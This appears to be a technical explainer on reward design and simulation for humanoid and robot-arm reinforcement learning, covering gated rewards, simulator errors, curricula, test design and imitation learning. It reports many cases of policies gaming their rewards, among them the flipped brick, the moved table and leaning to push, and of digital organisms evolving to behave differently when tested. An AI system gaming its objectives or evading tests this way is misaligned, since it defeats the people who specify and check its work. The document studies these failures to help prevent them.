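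No single target force suits every object. To hold a box of mass $m$ between two palms, each hand has to press with a force of at least $mg/(2\mu)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. For a 5-kilogram box and a coefficient of 0.5, that is 49 newtons per hand. With less force the box slips, and with far more the robot may crush it. Halving the friction coefficient doubles the force needed.

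In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the hand-written rewards that came with two sets of simulated tasks. The policies succeeded 74% of the time on twelve tabletop tasks, but only 8% of the time on four tasks in which a humanoid used its whole body, such as pushing a package or opening a door. The humanoid policies also received a fifth as much training, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

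### A staged reward for moving a box

Suppose a humanoid has to pick up a box from the floor, carry it two metres and set it down on a mark. Engineers usually divide such a task into stages and write a term for each:

$$a = e^{-4d}, \qquad \ell = \min\!\left(\frac{h}{0.3},\, 1\right)$$

The approach term $a$ depends on $d$, the average distance in metres between the hands and the sides of the box. The lift term $\ell$ depends on $h$, the height in metres of the box's lowest point. The grasp term $g$ is 1 while both hands press hard enough to hold the box and 0 otherwise, and the placing term $p$ is 1 while the box rests on the mark and 0 otherwise. The simplest reward adds them up:

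$$r = a + g + \ell + 2p$$

Placing has the largest weight, so the reward looks sensible. But a robot that holds the box in the air earns 3 points a step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its return for holding the box forever is 300. To place the box, it has to give up the grasp and lift terms, which together are worth as much as the placing term. If it then keeps its hands beside the box, it earns 3 points a step again. Suppose that lowering and releasing the box takes 50 steps, during which the robot earns an average of 2. The return for placing the box is then

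$$2 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{50} \times 300 \approx 260,$$

so the best policy never puts the box down. A robot that kicks the box to the mark and crouches beside it also earns 3 points a step.

Gating means multiplying a term by a condition, so that the robot earns the term only while the condition holds. A gated version of the reward is

$$r = (1-p)\,(a + g + g\,\ell) + 5\,m\,p,$$

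where $m$ becomes 1 once the robot has held the box clear of the floor with both hands. The robot now earns the lift term only while it grips the box, and the placing term only if it has lifted the box first. The placing term also replaces the earlier terms and is worth more than their sum.

| What the robot keeps doing | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its hands beside the box | 1 | 1 |
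| Grips the box on the floor | 2 | 2 |
| Holds the box in the air | 3 | 3 |
| Stays beside a box that it kicked to the mark | 3 | 0 |
| Stays beside a box that it carried to the mark | 3 | 5 |

Placing the box now returns about 380, compared with 300 for holding it. This makes placing the best policy, but training may still not find it. If the robot earns nothing after a failed attempt, trying to place the box is worthwhile only if at least 73% of attempts succeed, so early in training the robot earns more by holding it. Raising the final reward from 5 to 10 lowers that threshold to 37%. Potential-based shaping is another way to remove the reward for holding the box, because it rewards only changes in progress.

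Gates also have drawbacks. The lift term gives the robot no information until it has learned to grip, which brings back part of the sparse-reward problem. A robot may also exploit the condition itself. In this example, it could lift the box for an instant, drop it and kick it the rest of the way. To prevent this, the designer would have to reset $m$ to 0 whenever the box touched the floor away from the mark.

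### The flipped brick

Two often-repeated cases of exploited manipulation rewards date from 2017 and 2018, and both involve simulated arms. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained an arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. Their staged reward gave 0.125 per step for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for a finished stack.

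They trained ten agents on each of several versions of this reward. With a reward for stacking alone, the arm learned nothing. When they added the grasping reward, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward sped this up, but the arm still didn't progress beyond grasping. It learned the full task only when they also added a reward, given only during a grasp, that rose smoothly as the brick approached the other one. The finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

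Popov and colleagues also list three failures from the design process, including one in which the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began, as in the box example.

The third failure was the flipped brick mentioned earlier. In their list of reward components, Popov and colleagues describe the 3-centimetre height as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But one version of the code wrongly measured the height from the brick's bottom face, so turning the brick over earned the grasping reward without a grasp.

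The blog post by Krakovna and colleagues implies that the reward grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. According to a correction in the comments, the arm received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 centimetres up. Placing the brick upside down on the other one would have earned the same shaping reward but taken more effort.

With the published values, flipping the brick was not the best policy either. Flipping a brick at the start earns at most 37.5 points over the episode, whereas finishing a stack halfway through earns 75 in the second half alone. If the faulty version used similar values, the arm had found a flaw in the grasping term and got stuck exploiting it. Better training might have led it to stack the bricks despite the flaw.

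Popov and colleagues found that changing where episodes began could replace much of the shaping. When they started episodes at random points along the path of a trained policy, the arm learned from the stacking reward alone. All ten agents succeeded within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. The method needs a policy or a person that can already do the task.

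### The moved table

In the other case, from 2018, an arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. Mind Matters (2018) quotes this example from Krakovna's list. It comes from a user's bug report about FetchPush, a simulated pushing task that OpenAI had released for testing learning algorithms. Krakovna's entry is a single sentence with no figures, so it is an anecdote.

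The task's definition makes the story plausible. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for FetchPush, the goal is a point given by three coordinates, and the arm succeeds if the block is within 5 centimetres of it. The goal always lies on top of the table when an episode starts, but success does not depend on where the table is afterwards. If the table can slide, the arm can succeed by moving the table with the block on top instead of pushing the block.

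The user trained the arm with hindsight experience replay, which may have helped. This method treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to move the block to wherever it ended up, so an accidental shove of the table could teach the arm a way to move the block.

Even when the reward depends only on the outcome, a robot can learn to reach that outcome in an unwanted way, such as by moving the table. An engineer could penalise table movement or fix the table to the simulated floor. Fixing the table is simpler and prevents it from moving at all.

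### Leaning, kicking and holding on

Recent humanoid studies report similar failures. Lee and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target with both hands. One reward function had separate terms for hand contact and for the package's forward motion. The humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso and forearms against it, because the reward for forward motion was larger than the reward it lost through weak hand contact.

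The revised reward multiplied the forward term by the lower of the two hands' contact values. A robot that pushes with one hand has an average contact value of 0.5, but the lower value is 0, so it earns nothing for moving the package.

The task's success rate could not reveal this fault because it reached 100% while the humanoid was still leaning on the package. Lee and colleagues also had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rate how well videos of the robot matched the instruction. The rating rose from 0.30 out of 1 to 0.68 after further revisions. This rating is also a proxy, and other systems that judge from camera images have counted a grasp as successful when the robot only appeared to make it. In Lee and colleagues' study, another reward led the humanoid to throw the package.

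A humanoid basketball task in the study had a similar problem to the earlier arm that kept holding its brick. The robot had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket, but the rewards for catching consistently discouraged it from throwing. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current stage of the task as an input.

*Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 to carry a box using a single policy conditioned on the current phase of the task, such as approaching, crouching or lifting. According to the paper, ordinary reward tuning can leave a robot kicking or dragging the box instead. Earlier systems often trained a separate policy for each phase, which can make the transitions between them unreliable.

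### A published reward with gates

*CoorDex* (2026) gives the full reward for a simulated G1 with a five-fingered hand that grabs a bottle from a table while walking. The robot counts as grasping the bottle only if its fingertips are on average within 10 centimetres of it and at least two of them, including the thumb, press with more than 1 newton. This condition is harder to meet by accident than a test of the bottle's height. The paper says it gates the lifting and door-opening rewards to keep the robot from exploiting them without touching the object.

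| Term | Weight | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the bottle, up to 5 cm | 100 | The robot grasps the bottle |
| Forward speed of the bottle | 100 | The robot grasps it and has lifted it by 1 cm |
| Angle of the fridge door, up to 60° | 30 | The fingertips touch the handle |
| Time with the door open at least 35°, up to 1 second | 100 | The fingertips touch the handle |
| Fridge door swinging shut | −20 | None |
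| Walking past the bottle without grasping it | −20 | None |

The penalty for a closing door has no gate, so the robot cannot avoid it by letting go. The lift term shrinks as the bottle's vertical speed increases. At 0.2 metres per second the robot keeps 92% of the lift reward, but at 1 metre per second it keeps 14%, so it earns little by jerking the bottle upwards.

The robot earns a bonus of 500 for completing the bottle task and a separate reward of 100 per step for holding the bottle. If success ended the episode, the robot could earn more by holding the bottle just short of the goal.

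Even with these gates, a policy can stop halfway. The full system starts from two pretrained networks, one for body movements and one for hand movements, and the policy learns only to adjust their outputs. When the researchers replaced the hand network with direct control of the finger joints, the robot got its palm close to the bottle in 96% of episodes but lifted it in only 1%. In 90% of episodes it slowed sharply or stopped near the bottle and tried to grasp it from there. With both networks and the same reward, it succeeded in 55% of episodes and never stopped. The difference therefore came from how easily the robot could discover a grasp. An engineer who had seen only the version that stopped might have wasted time changing the reward weights.

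Other teams avoid writing such rewards. Seo and colleagues kept their walking reward short, but for lifting and pushing a box they trained the G1 to track recorded human movement. *HLO-AMP* (2026) also uses recorded movement, and includes the box in the simulation while the robot learns to imitate, so that the policy is trained with the contact forces. According to the paper, policies that follow a timed recording cannot do much beyond what the recording contains.

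### Force and damage

A robot can deliver a box to the right place and still crush it on the way. Some recent rewards include terms for force, but most of these help the robot keep its grip, and only some protect the object or its surroundings. *CoorDex* rewards grip force only up to 2 newtons, but no term in its bottle task penalises a crushing grip. The robot does lose 20 points for unwanted contact with the table above 5 newtons, but the penalty is the same for a heavy blow as for a knock barely over the limit. The foot-force penalty in *HiLo* instead grows in proportion to the excess force.

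For two-handed carrying, *AdaptManip* (2026) adds terms to the reward of a finished walking policy. The new terms reward pressing equally with both hands, because a box tends to shift or turn if one hand presses harder. They also reward keeping the hands correctly oriented towards the box, and penalise missing contact, sliding hands and movement of the box relative to the robot.

*OmniContact* (2026) gives its largest tracking weight, 1.0, to matching a planned pattern of hand and foot contacts. The term is $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the mean squared difference between the planned and actual contacts. If the pattern consists of four yes-or-no values, a robot that wrongly takes one hand off the box keeps 78% of this term, and one that gets all four values wrong keeps 37%. The incentive is therefore mild, although the other tracking terms also favour the planned movement.

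The force needed to push a heavy load changes with its mass and friction, so a fixed force target would be wrong for most loads. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) trains with boxes of random mass and uses model predictive control to calculate hand forces during training. The policy earns a reward for staying close to these forces and to the planned body motion. The comparison policy instead had separate reward terms for box speed, body speed, matching the two speeds, and keeping the hands from slipping. The researchers say that the comparison policy explored too much, while their method gave the robot more useful guidance. On hardware, their robot pushed loads of up to 290 kilograms, more than eight times its weight.

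Because these rewards are computed only during training, they can use contact forces that the real robot has no sensors to measure. But the simulator only estimates those forces, so a grip that stays under 2 newtons in simulation may be stronger or weaker on a real bottle.

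## The simulator, the training schedule and the tests as part of the specification

The contact forces in a simulator are estimates, and so is everything else it computes about the robot and its surroundings. PPO searches for the policy with the highest return under those estimates:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f_\xi(s_t, a_t)$$

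Here $r$ is the reward function and $f_\xi$ is the simulator's rule for computing the next state. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the physical settings of one episode, such as friction and mass, and $p$ is the distribution from which the training code draws them. Engineers choose $r$, $f$ and $p$, and a change to $f$ or $p$ can change which policy is best even if $r$ stays the same.

Bora, whose simulated humanoid crept forward when told to stand, extends the idea to the rest of the training process. Bora defines a proxy as any computable quantity that engineers use in place of something physical to steer or judge learning. These proxies are the reward, the threshold that decides when training gets harder, the statistic that summarises a test, and the reference motion that a robot has to imitate. Bora does not list the simulator, but it arguably belongs there most of all, because every reward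 that PPO maximises is computed from a simulated state.

### Free energy from contact errors

A simulator advances time in small steps, often of 5 milliseconds. A foot landing at 1 metre per second moves 5 millimetres in one such step, so it may already be slightly inside the floor when the simulator detects the contact. Some simulators then push the foot out with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, as if the floor were a stiff spring. Others use a hard-contact model, which calculates the force needed to keep the bodies from overlapping and limits the sideways force to the friction coefficient times the load. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a hard-contact model that ran at about 900,000 time steps a second on a desktop computer. They needed that speed because a complicated policy takes hundreds of millions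 of samples to train.

Faster simulators are often less accurate, and a learning algorithm can exploit the errors. The best-known examples come from simulated evolution, where a fitness score takes the place of the return. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator of soft-bodied creatures that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The force that corrected the overlap pushed the cells out again and gave the creatures extra energy, which let them vibrate quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

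Karl Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from the way the simulator calculated movement. It used Euler's method, which applies the speed and force at the start of a step to the whole step. If a limb swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, without damping, this multiplies its energy at every step by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With steps of 5 milliseconds, a limb that swings once a second gains about 22% in energy over that second. A limb that swings five times a second ends up with about 130 times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures twitched small body parts quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Simulators for robots now usually update the speed first and use the new speed to move the body, which prevents this build-up.

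Other creatures exploited programming errors. Some of Sims's jumpers threw themselves into the air by touching two corners of their bodies together in a certain way. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the program scored as a gentle landing.

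Researchers noticed these cases because the motion looked impossible or the score was suspiciously good. A simulated floor with slightly too much grip would produce a plausible walk, and researchers might not notice the error until the real robot slipped.

### Training across many versions of the physics

Domain randomisation reduces the reward a policy can gain by exploiting errors in the simulator. A gait that works only at one exact value of friction will fail in most episodes if friction varies between episodes. Seo and colleagues vary friction, body mass, the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers and the delay before a command takes effect, and for the Unitree G1 they also vary the centre of mass. In their standard setting, they push the robot every 5 to 10 seconds.

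Randomisation helps only with the quantities that engineers vary. All the simulated robots share the same equations and time step, so a robot that gains energy by sinking into the ground could do so at any level of friction.

The range of friction coefficients used in training also affects how cautiously the robot moves. A foot that carries load $N$ can push sideways with a force of at most $\mu N$, so a robot can accelerate at no more than about $\mu g$ without slipping. That limit is 7.8 metres per second squared on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 2.0 on one with a coefficient of 0.2. A policy that trains on both floors and cannot tell them apart does best to accelerate gently on both. For this reason, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, regard domain randomisation as a poor fit for agile movement.

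In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of ranges for the physical settings in training matters on a real robot. They trained the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run at 2 metres per second and timed it on a 5-metre track. They kept the reward, which a language model had written, fixed while they changed the physics used in training. To find sensible limits, they varied one physical setting at a time and recorded the values at which a first policy still worked.

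| Physics during training | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No randomisation | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Ranges that engineers had designed for an earlier project | 1.35 ± 0.16 |
| Everything within the limits | 1.43 ± 0.45 |
| Narrower ranges picked at random within the limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 |
| Narrower ranges picked by a language model within the limits: average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| The same: best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
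| Ranges picked by a language model without the limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 |

The same reward gave results from near zero to 1.83 metres per second. Without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' safety cut-out. Policies trained on everything within the limits, which allowed friction coefficients from 0 to 10, used more hip torque than they needed. The table unfairly favours the best set of ranges, because Ma and colleagues identified it by testing all 16 on the robot. They could not choose it in simulation, since each policy had trained under different physics. The average is a fairer comparison, and it is still better than the result of training without randomisation.

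The reward mattered too. An earlier method asked a language model only for a high score in simulation, and the resulting policy did not move forward on the real track. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors. When they also asked the language model for safety terms, the policy trained with the new reward reached 1.21 metres per second without randomisation.

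Wide randomisation also makes learning harder. When Seo and colleagues pushed their humanoids every 1 to 3 seconds, PPO struggled, but their faster algorithms still learned to walk.

### Measuring what the motors really do

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. A robot's rigid parts follow well-known mechanics, but its motors are much harder to model. The joints of ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Hwangbo and colleagues used, contain springs, gears and their own control software, each of which adds delay or friction. An earlier model of these joints had nearly a hundred parameters.

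Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations with a small neural network. It predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded angle, both now and at 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. To collect training data, they moved the robot's feet up and down in waves of different sizes and speeds while somebody disturbed the robot by hand. Recording all twelve joints at once gave them more than a million samples in less than four minutes. On data not used for training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor that delivers any torque instantly.

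They then trained walking policies by the same procedure with three motor models and ran them on the robot. With the idealised motor model, ANYmal could not take one step without falling. It did no better with a detailed set of equations that the researchers had tuned for more than a week. In both cases the legs shook violently, probably because the delays in the models were wrong. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes under random joystick commands without failing. Its average error in forward speed was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% in simulation. The policies kept working for more than three months while the team added about 2 kilograms to the robot and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

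The comparison is strong evidence that the simulator is part of the specification, since only the motor model changed. But the method needs joints that can measure torque, and it assumes that each motor works independently, which is not true of hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply. The network also took up about half of the simulation time. Hwangbo and colleagues still randomised the rest of the body, using 30 versions of the robot with masses varied by up to 15% in either direction.

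### Correcting the simulator with recordings

Gao and colleagues correct the whole simulation instead of one component. Their method, ASAP, starts with a policy that has learned in simulation to imitate a human movement. They run it on a real Unitree G1 and record the motion with cameras. They then replay the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot ends up somewhere slightly different. A second policy, $\pi^\Delta$, learns to adjust the commands so that the simulated robot follows the recording:

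$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the correction learns to reduce the leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. Gao and colleagues then train the original policy further in the corrected simulator, with the same reward, and run it on the robot without the correction.

The learned correction was tested by treating one simulator as the real world and another as the training simulator. After a one-second replay, the bodies were 80.8 millimetres out of place on average without a correction. The conventional approach, adjusting the masses and joint settings to fit the data, reduced the average error to 77.6 millimetres, while the learned correction reduced it to 37.9.

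The gains on the real robot were smaller. The error in body position fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a basketball celebration that the correction had not been trained on. Gao and colleagues compared only these two movements, and had chosen movements with an obvious mismatch between simulation and reality.

The data are hard to collect. Fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during collection. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, which needed 100. The method also requires a motion-capture studio. The correction is trained with its own reward, which includes a penalty on large adjustments. When Gao and colleagues made that penalty too heavy, the replays became less accurate, so engineers have to tune its weight as well.

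### A threshold that never refuses

Engineers usually train with a curriculum, which begins with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the policy improves. Its settings can determine whether the policy learns the task. When Gao and colleagues trained the G1 to jump, the robot failed early on and learned to stay on the ground because this avoided the penalties for a bad landing. They solved this partly by changing when episodes ended. At first the robot could stray up to 1.5 metres from the reference motion, which is more than its own height, and they gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 metres. This let the robot learn to balance before it had to jump accurately.

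Many curricula advance when an average passes a threshold, and Bora shows mathematically why this can go wrong. Suppose a robot has to follow a movement with $n$ joints, and the curriculum checks the error averaged over all joints and the whole movement. One joint misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, and every other error is at most $\varepsilon$. The bad joint adds at most $\rho e^*/n$ to the average, so

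$$\bar{e} \;\le\; \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

The average is certain to stay below a threshold $\tau$ whenever

$$e^* < \frac{n\,(\tau - \varepsilon)}{\rho}.$$

With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians and a miss that lasts 30% of the movement, a single joint would have to be off by 8.3 radians to fail the check if the other joints are perfect. If the others are off by 0.05, the figure is 6.7. Both are more than a full turn, which is further than a hip can miss, so the check cannot detect a single-joint failure of this length.

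Bora's robot had this problem while learning to stand on one leg. It kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians). Because this error lasted for 30% of the movement and was averaged over ten joints, it added only about 0.03 radians to the average error, which was 0.06 to 0.07 radians in the training log. The curriculum made the movement larger seven times, each time almost as soon as its rules allowed. Adding a rule against falling did not help, because the robot did not fall with both feet on the ground.

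A lower threshold could also reject good imitations, since an average error of 0.07 radians could come from ten joints that each miss by four degrees. Bora instead checks the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, and requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than 1 newton for part of the movement. Engineers should also count how often a threshold holds training back, because one that never does provides no information about whether the robot has learned the skill.

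Thresholds can also be too strict. Bora at one point required the foot to be off the ground for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half size, the foot was off the ground for only about 30%. Playing the reference motion once in the simulator before training would have exposed the mistake.

Stopping and resuming training can also change the task the robot practises, because the saved file usually contains the network but not the curriculum level. Bora's robot had worked up to commands of 1.7 metres per second, but the next stage of training started again at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds. The terrain also became easier, while the reward stayed the same.

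PPO gives the policy nothing for passing such a threshold, and passing usually makes the next rewards harder to earn, so Bora overstates the similarity in arguing that a policy optimises against the threshold just as it does against a reward. The standing robot kept its feet down because the hand-made reference motion left its weight too far to one side, and lifting a foot would have toppled it. The threshold did not cause this failure, but it hid the problem and let training move on.

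### Tests that mislead

Engineers often take their measurements from training runs, but in those runs the policy adds random noise to its commands. In Bora's log for the leg lift, the foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height. When Bora switched the noise off, the foot did not lift at all. The noise was about 40 degrees at the ankle, compared with 6 degrees at the hips. It kept tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. Collecting more samples would not have removed this error. Bora now tests policies without noise and counts a foot's height only if the foot carries less than 1 newton.

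The timing of a push can also make a test misleading. To measure how well a robot recovers from a push, engineers commonly start many simulated copies together, let them walk for a fixed time and push them all at once. Bora found that 88% of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side.

The reason is that a walking robot is easier to knock over at some points in its stride than at others. If all the copies start together, the push reaches them at the same point, so the test measures the risk at that one moment:

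$$\hat{p} \;\to\; p(\text{fall} \mid \phi_0) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\text{fall} \mid \phi)\, d\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the point in the stride, $\phi_0$ is the point at which the push arrived, and $P$ is the stride duration. Testing more robots does not help, so Bora pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is longer than a stride, and pooled the results over four directions.

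| Share of robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.6 m/s | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now knock over more robots, as they should. An apparent difference between pushes from the left and right also disappeared. The tests used 32 robots, so some of the smaller gaps, such as 27% versus 35%, could be due to chance. The argument about timing applies to any regular gait.

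A summary can also hide a failure that the test recorded. One of Bora's programs searched for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it reported a clean result even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another side. A claim that a robot survives a push from every direction has to be based on the result for the worst direction.

These errors did not require the policy to adapt to the test, but candidates can adapt when a test is used to decide which of them survive. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After Ofria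 randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to use their speed only some of the time, so that some of them passed. He finally solved the problem by measuring their speed in the environment where they lived.

An engineer who trains many policies and keeps the one with the highest test score applies a mild version of the same pressure. In Bora's original push test, the top-scoring policy might be the one whose stride happened to be at a stable point when the push came.

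### What only the robot reveals

Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in cannot reveal that simulator's own errors. Screening it in a second simulator, as Radosavovic and colleagues did, reveals some of them, but both simulators may leave out the same things.

A simulated episode of 20 seconds, for example, is too short to show a robot overheating, even if the simulator models temperature. The motors of Gao and colleagues' robots overheated even though the training reward penalised torque beyond a limit. Global Times' *Unitree G1 robot’s ‘heatstroke’ during Mount Taishan race sparks debate* describes a G1 that overheated on a mountain course with more than 3,100 steps and was carried away on a stretcher. An expert told the newspaper the robot had generated heat faster than it could get rid of it. Unitree said the robot might have entered without any tuning.

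Real robots also break. According to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026), Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg when it failed a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou. The article gives no cause. In a simulator that treats the limbs as rigid bodies, the leg would not have broken.

Some failures occur because people use a robot in a situation its training did not include. In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1 hanging from a crane and thrashing so hard that it knocked over equipment. Fox News' *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears* quotes Cix Liv, who handled the robot and posted the video, as explaining that the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If Liv is right, the reward was not at fault. Liv's explanation is plausible because a policy trained only on a floor will try to regain its balance with movements that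 do nothing in mid-air. But Liv had asked people to share the video to help pay for repairs, and VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* notes that nobody had independently verified the account.

People often confuse this video with one from May 2025, in which a different H1 thrashed on a tether and nearly hit two workers. No reliable explanation of that incident has appeared. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* raises the possibility that the robot registered a tether at its head as a loss of balance.

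The training simulator usually contains no bystanders either. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* reports that a Unitree G1 fell during a performance and kicked a man who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival manufacturer Booster Robotics, blamed a policy trained to do whatever it takes to stand up again. Chen has a commercial interest and does not claim to have seen Unitree's reward, so his explanation is unconfirmed. Other videos do show fallen G1 robots thrashing in a similar way.

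Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to get up after a fall. Getting it to stand was as easy as their other tasks, but they needed several revisions of the reward and about a week of work to make it do so without hard impacts or fast-swinging legs.

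## Recorded human motion as the specification

Engineers can show a robot good movement instead of describing it in formulas. A recording of a person getting up from the floor lasts three or four seconds and gives the position and speed of every limb throughout. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used such recordings as reference motions for simulated characters. Its humanoid learned to get up, walk, kick and do backflips, each from a clip of no more than about five seconds.

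### A reward for matching a recording

At every step, DeepMimic's reward compares the character with the recording at the same moment. The policy receives a clock value that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, so that it can keep time. The imitation reward is

$$r^I = 0.65\,e^{-2E_p} + 0.1\,e^{-0.1E_v} + 0.15\,e^{-40E_e} + 0.1\,e^{-10E_c}$$

Each $E$ is a sum of squared errors. $E_p$ covers the joint rotations in radians, $E_v$ the joint speeds, $E_e$ the positions of the hands and feet in metres, and $E_c$ the position of the body's centre of mass. If one joint is off by 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the pose term falls to 0.84. If all twelve joints are off by that much, it falls to 0.12. The weights stayed the same for every skill, whereas Wu and colleagues had to choose different weights for a walk and a goose-step.

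A recording does not contain a goal, so Peng and colleagues added a goal reward, weighted 0.3 against 0.7 for imitation. They tested this on a kick and a baseball pitch that had to hit a randomly placed target, with 100 trials for each policy.

| Reward during training | Kicks that hit | Throws that hit |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and goal | 99% | 75% |
| Recording only | 19% | 5% |
| Goal only | 55% | 93% |

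The humanoid trained only on the goal had the highest success rate on the throwing task, but it ran to the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. Imitating a recorded pitch lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points but made the humanoid throw the ball.

### The backflip that became a hop

DeepMimic relied on two training settings besides the reward. Each episode started at a random moment in the recording, such as halfway through a jump. An episode ended early, with no further reward, if the torso or head touched the ground. Peng and colleagues removed each setting in turn and measured the return as a share of the maximum.

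| Skill | Both settings | Every episode starts at the same pose | Episodes continue after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without the random starts, the humanoid never learned the backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. A jump earns a high return only if the character can land, and early in training a policy that jumps and crashes earns less than one that stays on its feet. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets the policy practise the rotation and the landing before it has learned to take off.

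The hop still earned 92% of the return for the full flip, presumably because it matched the recording before take-off and after landing. An engineer looking only at the returns could easily have missed that there was no flip. The full flip earned more, so the failure came from learning getting stuck rather than from the reward.

When episodes continued after a fall, the character could learn to lie on the ground and mime the movement. Peng and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, although they say the behaviours were consistent when they repeated a run. The recording only partly specifies a backflip, because the starting poses and the rule for ending an episode also determine what the policy learns.

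### A classifier that judges style

DeepMimic's clock ties the policy to the clip's timing. With many clips, the engineer also needs a rule for choosing which one the policy should follow at each moment. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) removed the need for both the clock and the rule with adversarial motion priors. They trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's movement, and rewarded the policy for movement that the discriminator classified as recorded.

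The discriminator $D$ receives two successive moments of movement and outputs a number. Training pushes that number towards 1 for recorded movement and towards −1 for the policy's:

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pol}}\big[(D+1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big]$$

The last term, with $w$ set to 10, keeps the output from changing sharply close to recorded movement. Without it, performance swung widely during training. The policy's style reward is

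$$r^S = \max\!\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big],$$

which is 1 if the discriminator is sure that the movement is recorded, 0.75 if it cannot tell ($D = 0$) and 0 if it is sure that the movement is the policy's. Peng and colleagues gave the style reward and the task reward a weight of 0.5 each.

The discriminator's inputs are the speed of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. They do not include the task or a particular clip to match, so the policy can combine movements from different clips. One experiment used 56 clips of eight people, 434 seconds in all. The humanoid walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, without a hand-written rule for changing gait.

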